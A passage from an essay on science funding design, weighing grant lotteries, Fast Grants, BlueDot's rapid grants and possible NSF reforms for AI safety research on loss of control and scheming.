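If the program had funded its top 20 proposals, those ranked 21st to 50th would have had no chance. The lottery helps them at the expense of those ranked 11th to 20th, whose chance falls from 100 percent to 25, and it changes nothing for the bottom 50. A loss-of-control proposal might therefore benefit if one skeptic's low score kept it out of the top 20, but the lottery doesn't help a proposal that most reviewers consider science fiction.

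The instructions for the initial screening therefore matter more than the draw. As with golden tickets, a proposal on scheming has a much better chance if the minimum standard is only that the plan is sound, not that the question is important.

The usual argument for drawing lots is that reviewers can't reliably rank the middle group. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian analysis in which 59 percent of 620 winning grants would sometimes have lost with different reviewers. But a draw with equal odds ignores whatever reviewers do know. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that a funder can reject a proposal that is clearly better than one it funds.

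Wang tested how much reviewers know about work they reject, using 10,625 papers that a machine learning conference turned down between 2017 and 2024. The test compared ways to fill a few hypothetical extra places each year from the rejected papers. The papers with the highest average scores earned more citations than a random draw. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as the random draw when the extra places equaled 10 percent of the year's acceptances.

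This evidence comes from a field much closer to alignment than medicine is. However, Wang's draw included every rejected paper, while funders usually draw only from proposals that have passed a first cut. The papers were also finished work, and Wang could verify later citations for only 70 percent of them. The result supports setting a fairly high bar for entering a lottery, although this would also exclude more of the proposals that divide reviewers.

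### Why competition wastes effort

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, make a different argument for lotteries. Funders use proposals only to find good research. Writing and polishing a proposal may sharpen the idea a little, but researchers could have spent most of that time on science.

In the simplest version of their model, reviewers rank proposals perfectly and researchers care only about the science. Everyone with a good enough idea writes an equally strong proposal, just strong enough that the researcher with the next-best idea doesn't find it worthwhile to compete. For the winner with the weakest idea, writing the proposal displaces as much science as the grant produces. In a lottery, a proposal that qualifies gets only a chance of a grant, so it is worth less effort.

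The table applies their formulas and sample numbers to 100 researchers and 20 awards. The best possible project has a value of 1, and the figures are rounded.

| Rule | Value of funded research | Research lost to writing | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 20 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Fund the top 10, draw 10 from the next 40 | 14.4 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Draw all 20 from the top 50 | 12.9 | 7.1 | 5.9 |

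The full lottery funds research worth 17 percent less, but its net value is about 45 percent higher because researchers lose much less time. Gross and Bergstrom didn't base their numbers on data, so the direction of the difference matters more than its size. Real reviewers also make mistakes, which reduces the waste in an ordinary competition because extra polish is less likely to help a proposal win. But the waste grows as awards become scarcer. Their example of a low success rate is 15 percent, close to NSF's apparent rate in 2026.

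Their model also implies that shorter forms save little time, because applicants put in whatever effort the prize justifies. In 2012 two of NSF's biology divisions introduced a two-stage competition, partly to reduce applicants' work, but the total work barely fell and NSF later dropped the scheme. Australia's medical research council halved the length of its applications in 2014, but researchers spent more time on them. NSF's planned applications of a few pages might therefore save less time than their length suggests, unless the odds of winning are good.

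Rewording a proposal to suit reviewers is also a form of polishing. Suppose the study of unwatched models would rank 30th out of 100 proposals if framed around loss of control, and 8th if framed around evaluation.

| Rule | Loss-of-control version | Evaluation version | Gain from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 20 | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Fund the top 10, draw 10 from the next 40 | 25% | 100% | 75 points |
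| Draw all 20 from the top 50 | 40% | 40% | None |

Only the full lottery removes the incentive to reword a proposal, and only for a team confident of ranking in the top 50. A team that expects to rank 60th still has good reason to try to reach the top 50 by writing about testing.

### Lotteries in use

According to Research Professional News, the Swiss National Science Foundation tried a lottery in a postdoctoral program from 2018 to 2020 and then extended it to all its programs, but only to choose between proposals of equal merit. Heyard (2021) describes a statistical method for identifying such proposals, which estimates each proposal's rank and how uncertain that rank is. In one Swiss call that Wang examined, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line. A tie-breaking draw would help only those whose overall assessment was also close to the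 line.

The British Academy goes much further with its small grants for the humanities and social sciences, which are worth up to £10,000. Since 2022 its fellows have decided only whether each application is good enough, and the academy has drawn all the winners at random from those that pass. About 60 percent pass, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In the 2025–26 round the academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19 percent. If the usual share passed, each application in the draw had about a one in three chance of winning.

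Before the lottery, the program attracted about 600 applications a round. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy*, compared the program with two of the academy's fellowship programs and estimated that the lottery brought in about 500 extra applicants a year. The comparison makes it less likely that a general trend explains the increase. The number of Asian and British Asian applicants rose disproportionately, and the academy says their share of awards rose from 11 to 17 percent. One of the three researchers works for the academy.

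These numbers make it less clear that lotteries save time overall. If each applicant spends half as long but twice as many apply, the total is unchanged. The numbers also show only who applied and won, and don't measure how unusual the ideas were. The Volkswagen Foundation reports that research on its draws found that they encourage riskier proposals, which is more relevant to alignment researchers, but the foundation has an interest in the scheme's success.

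Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has chosen winners by lottery from applications that pass peer review. This let Barnett, Blakely and colleagues treat the draw as an experiment in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, which followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the losers' rate, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.39, so the study can't show whether the grants helped. It also doesn't compare a lottery with a panel. A much larger agency could run the same kind of study with far more researchers.

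A German foundation that funds new ideas in higher education holds a lottery before peer review. In 2024, 6,033 people sent it summaries of at most 1,500 characters. It drew 500 eligible summaries at random, received 461 full proposals and funded 152 after peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimated that everyone's time cost €4.2 million, 68 percent less than under ordinary review. The estimated saving depends partly on applicants' guesses about whether they would have written a full proposal without the lottery. Applicants split almost evenly over which system they preferred, and only 35 percent thought the lottery was fairer.

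Holding the lottery before review would not spare a proposal on AI scheming from skeptical reviewers, who would still assess it if it were drawn. It could still attract researchers who never apply because they expect to be rejected. Preparing the summary took applicants and their collaborators about 11 hours, compared with 72 for a full proposal.

### Fast Grants in 2020

In March 2020 Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen worried that NIH was too slow to fund research on COVID-19, so they launched Fast Grants to get emergency money to scientists (Fortune, 2023). The application took less than half an hour, according to the founders' account, *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, published by a16z. Only scientists who ran their own labs or research programs and were already working on the disease could apply.

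About 20 reviewers, mostly early-career scientists from leading universities and labs, vetted more than 6,000 applications. At least three reviewers read each winning application, but they didn't have to agree, because the aim was to find projects that one or two reviewers strongly supported. The first applicants received decisions within 48 hours and later ones within two weeks. The program raised over $50 million in 2020 and made more than 260 grants, an average of about $190,000 each if it gave away all the money.

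In a survey of recipients, 64 percent said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and another 32 percent said the grant sped it up by a few months. Under their usual funding, 57 percent said they spent more than a quarter of their time on applications. If they could spend their existing money freely, 78 percent said they would change their research "a lot," and 44 percent said they would pursue more hypotheses that others consider unlikely.

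The respondents had just received money from the organization surveying them, and the founders concede that most might eventually have found funding elsewhere. Still, the last figure suggests that ordinary funding discourages even successful scientists from pursuing some unpopular ideas.

Fast Grants also had the advantage that its reviewers already accepted that the pandemic was real. An AI safety fund could not assume that reviewers outside its own community accept the risk it addresses. The founders of Fast Grants estimate that each reviewer spent 20 to 40 hours on the program, or about four to eight minutes of reviewing per application in total. Reviewers can recognize a useful experiment on an agreed problem that quickly, but they can also dismiss loss of control of AI as science fiction.

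### Fast money for AI safety

Some private funders avoid that problem by choosing people who already take AI risk seriously. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, offers grants of up to $20,000. The application takes about 15 minutes and a decision takes about five days, according to BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*. The program has awarded $4.3 million across 1,362 grants, an average of about $3,200.

The program began with much smaller grants. BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes the first 77, most of which paid for computing to test models, train small ones or repeat earlier safety research. At the prices assumed earlier, $10,000 would cover a study of common misbehavior in a leading commercial model, but even the maximum grant would support a doctoral student for only four months.

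An NSF applicant can best use such a grant to collect preliminary data, which EAGER grants aren't meant to fund. The team studying unwatched models could use BlueDot's money to run its first 40 pairs of tasks, then apply to NSF with the results a few weeks later.

Larger sums are available almost as quickly. In 2026 Oliver Habryka, the critic of government funding quoted earlier, started a platform with funding rounds planned every three months, and expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first. According to the announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, donors can fund projects directly or follow the recommendations of evaluators they trust. They can also give individuals a budget to spend immediately. If one of these individuals gives a project $10,000 and the next round also funds it, the first $10,000 of the project's funding from that round refills the individual's budget. A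 researcher can therefore start work immediately, while someone else bears the risk that the next round doesn't fund the project.

### The costs of speed and chance

Fast decisions leave little room for feedback. A reviewer with eight minutes probably wouldn't notice a missing control task in the study of unwatched models. A lottery leaves more room, because the reviewers who make the first cut can still write comments. Applicants who lose the draw also learn that their plan was good enough. The British Academy's chief executive told Times Higher Education (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025) that rejected applicants accept the result more readily. Fang and Casadevall suggest in *Research Funding* that sound proposals could stay eligible for future funding. With a 25 percent chance in each round, an unrevised proposal would have a 68 percent chance of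 winning within four rounds.

Quick decisions also lead to mistakes. The founders of Fast Grants say they worried more about missing important work than about looking silly, and that many of their grants don't appear to have led to useful discoveries. Accepting that risk is reasonable for a $3,000 test of a model but harder to defend for a five-year award.

Fast private funding also depends on very few people. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 survey of the field, lists one full-time grantmaker each at BlueDot, the online funding platform Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. BlueDot says its course participants and other active members of the AI safety community are more likely to win its grants. A professor of game theory with a good idea and no connections might do better with NSF. Fast Grants had a similar, unintended bias. Its reviewers didn't formally consider an applicant's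 institution, but a large share of the grants went to people at the top 20 institutions.

Starting in 2017, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which ran it. It closed in 2026 when its managers stepped back. In *Closing the LTFF*, its departing head wrote that the fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgment, so a new team shouldn't inherit the name. The post also says that many of the most exciting grants had created legal risks for the charity behind the fund, which had gradually limited what its author was willing to consider. So even a small private fund devoted to AI risk had reasons to avoid unusual projects.

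Private funders answer mainly to their donors, though the successor fund promises quarterly public reports on what it supports and why. NSF has to satisfy Congress. In 2013, a congressional committee chair questioned five of its social science grants. If a chair questioned a grant awarded by lottery, NSF would have to explain that it was chosen partly by chance. NSF could publish the rules and let outsiders watch the draw, which would make favoritism harder than it is on a panel. Gross and Bergstrom nevertheless accept that lotteries may be politically untenable.

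### What NSF could adopt now

NSF could probably start with a tie-breaking lottery, since reviewers' ratings are only advisory. A program could announce in its call that it will draw lots among proposals it can't rank against each other, and the program officer would then recommend the winners. A full lottery would be a bigger step, because program officers would lose most of their ability to balance the portfolio. Drawing lots before any review would be even harder to reconcile with NSF's practice of judging proposals on Intellectual Merit and Broader Impacts.

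Political approval could undermine even a modest lottery. Suppose a program draws 10 winners from 40 proposals, and a senior appointee then removes the two that concern loss of control over AI, so those teams gain nothing from the draw. NSF could reduce this danger by having the appointee check all 40 proposals for eligibility and national interest before the draw, and by publishing the number removed.

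Program officers can also copy the Fast Grants rule that one or two strong supporters are enough to fund a proposal. NSF could promise to answer every outline for an EAGER or RAPID grant within two weeks, so researchers would know quickly whether to look elsewhere. It couldn't decide on the grant itself within 48 hours, as Fast Grants did, while awards still need several approvals and a financial review.

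Pilot grants of $20,000 would need more changes. NSF would have to relax its rule against using EAGER for preliminary data, and a university that charges 55 percent overhead would leave the team about $12,900. Processing hundreds of tiny awards would strain an agency that has lost a third of its staff. NSF could pay an outside organization to run the program, as DARPA does with Riverside Research for AI Forge. NSF would then have to decide whether that organization could pick judges who believe in the risk, as BlueDot does, or had to include people who doubt it.
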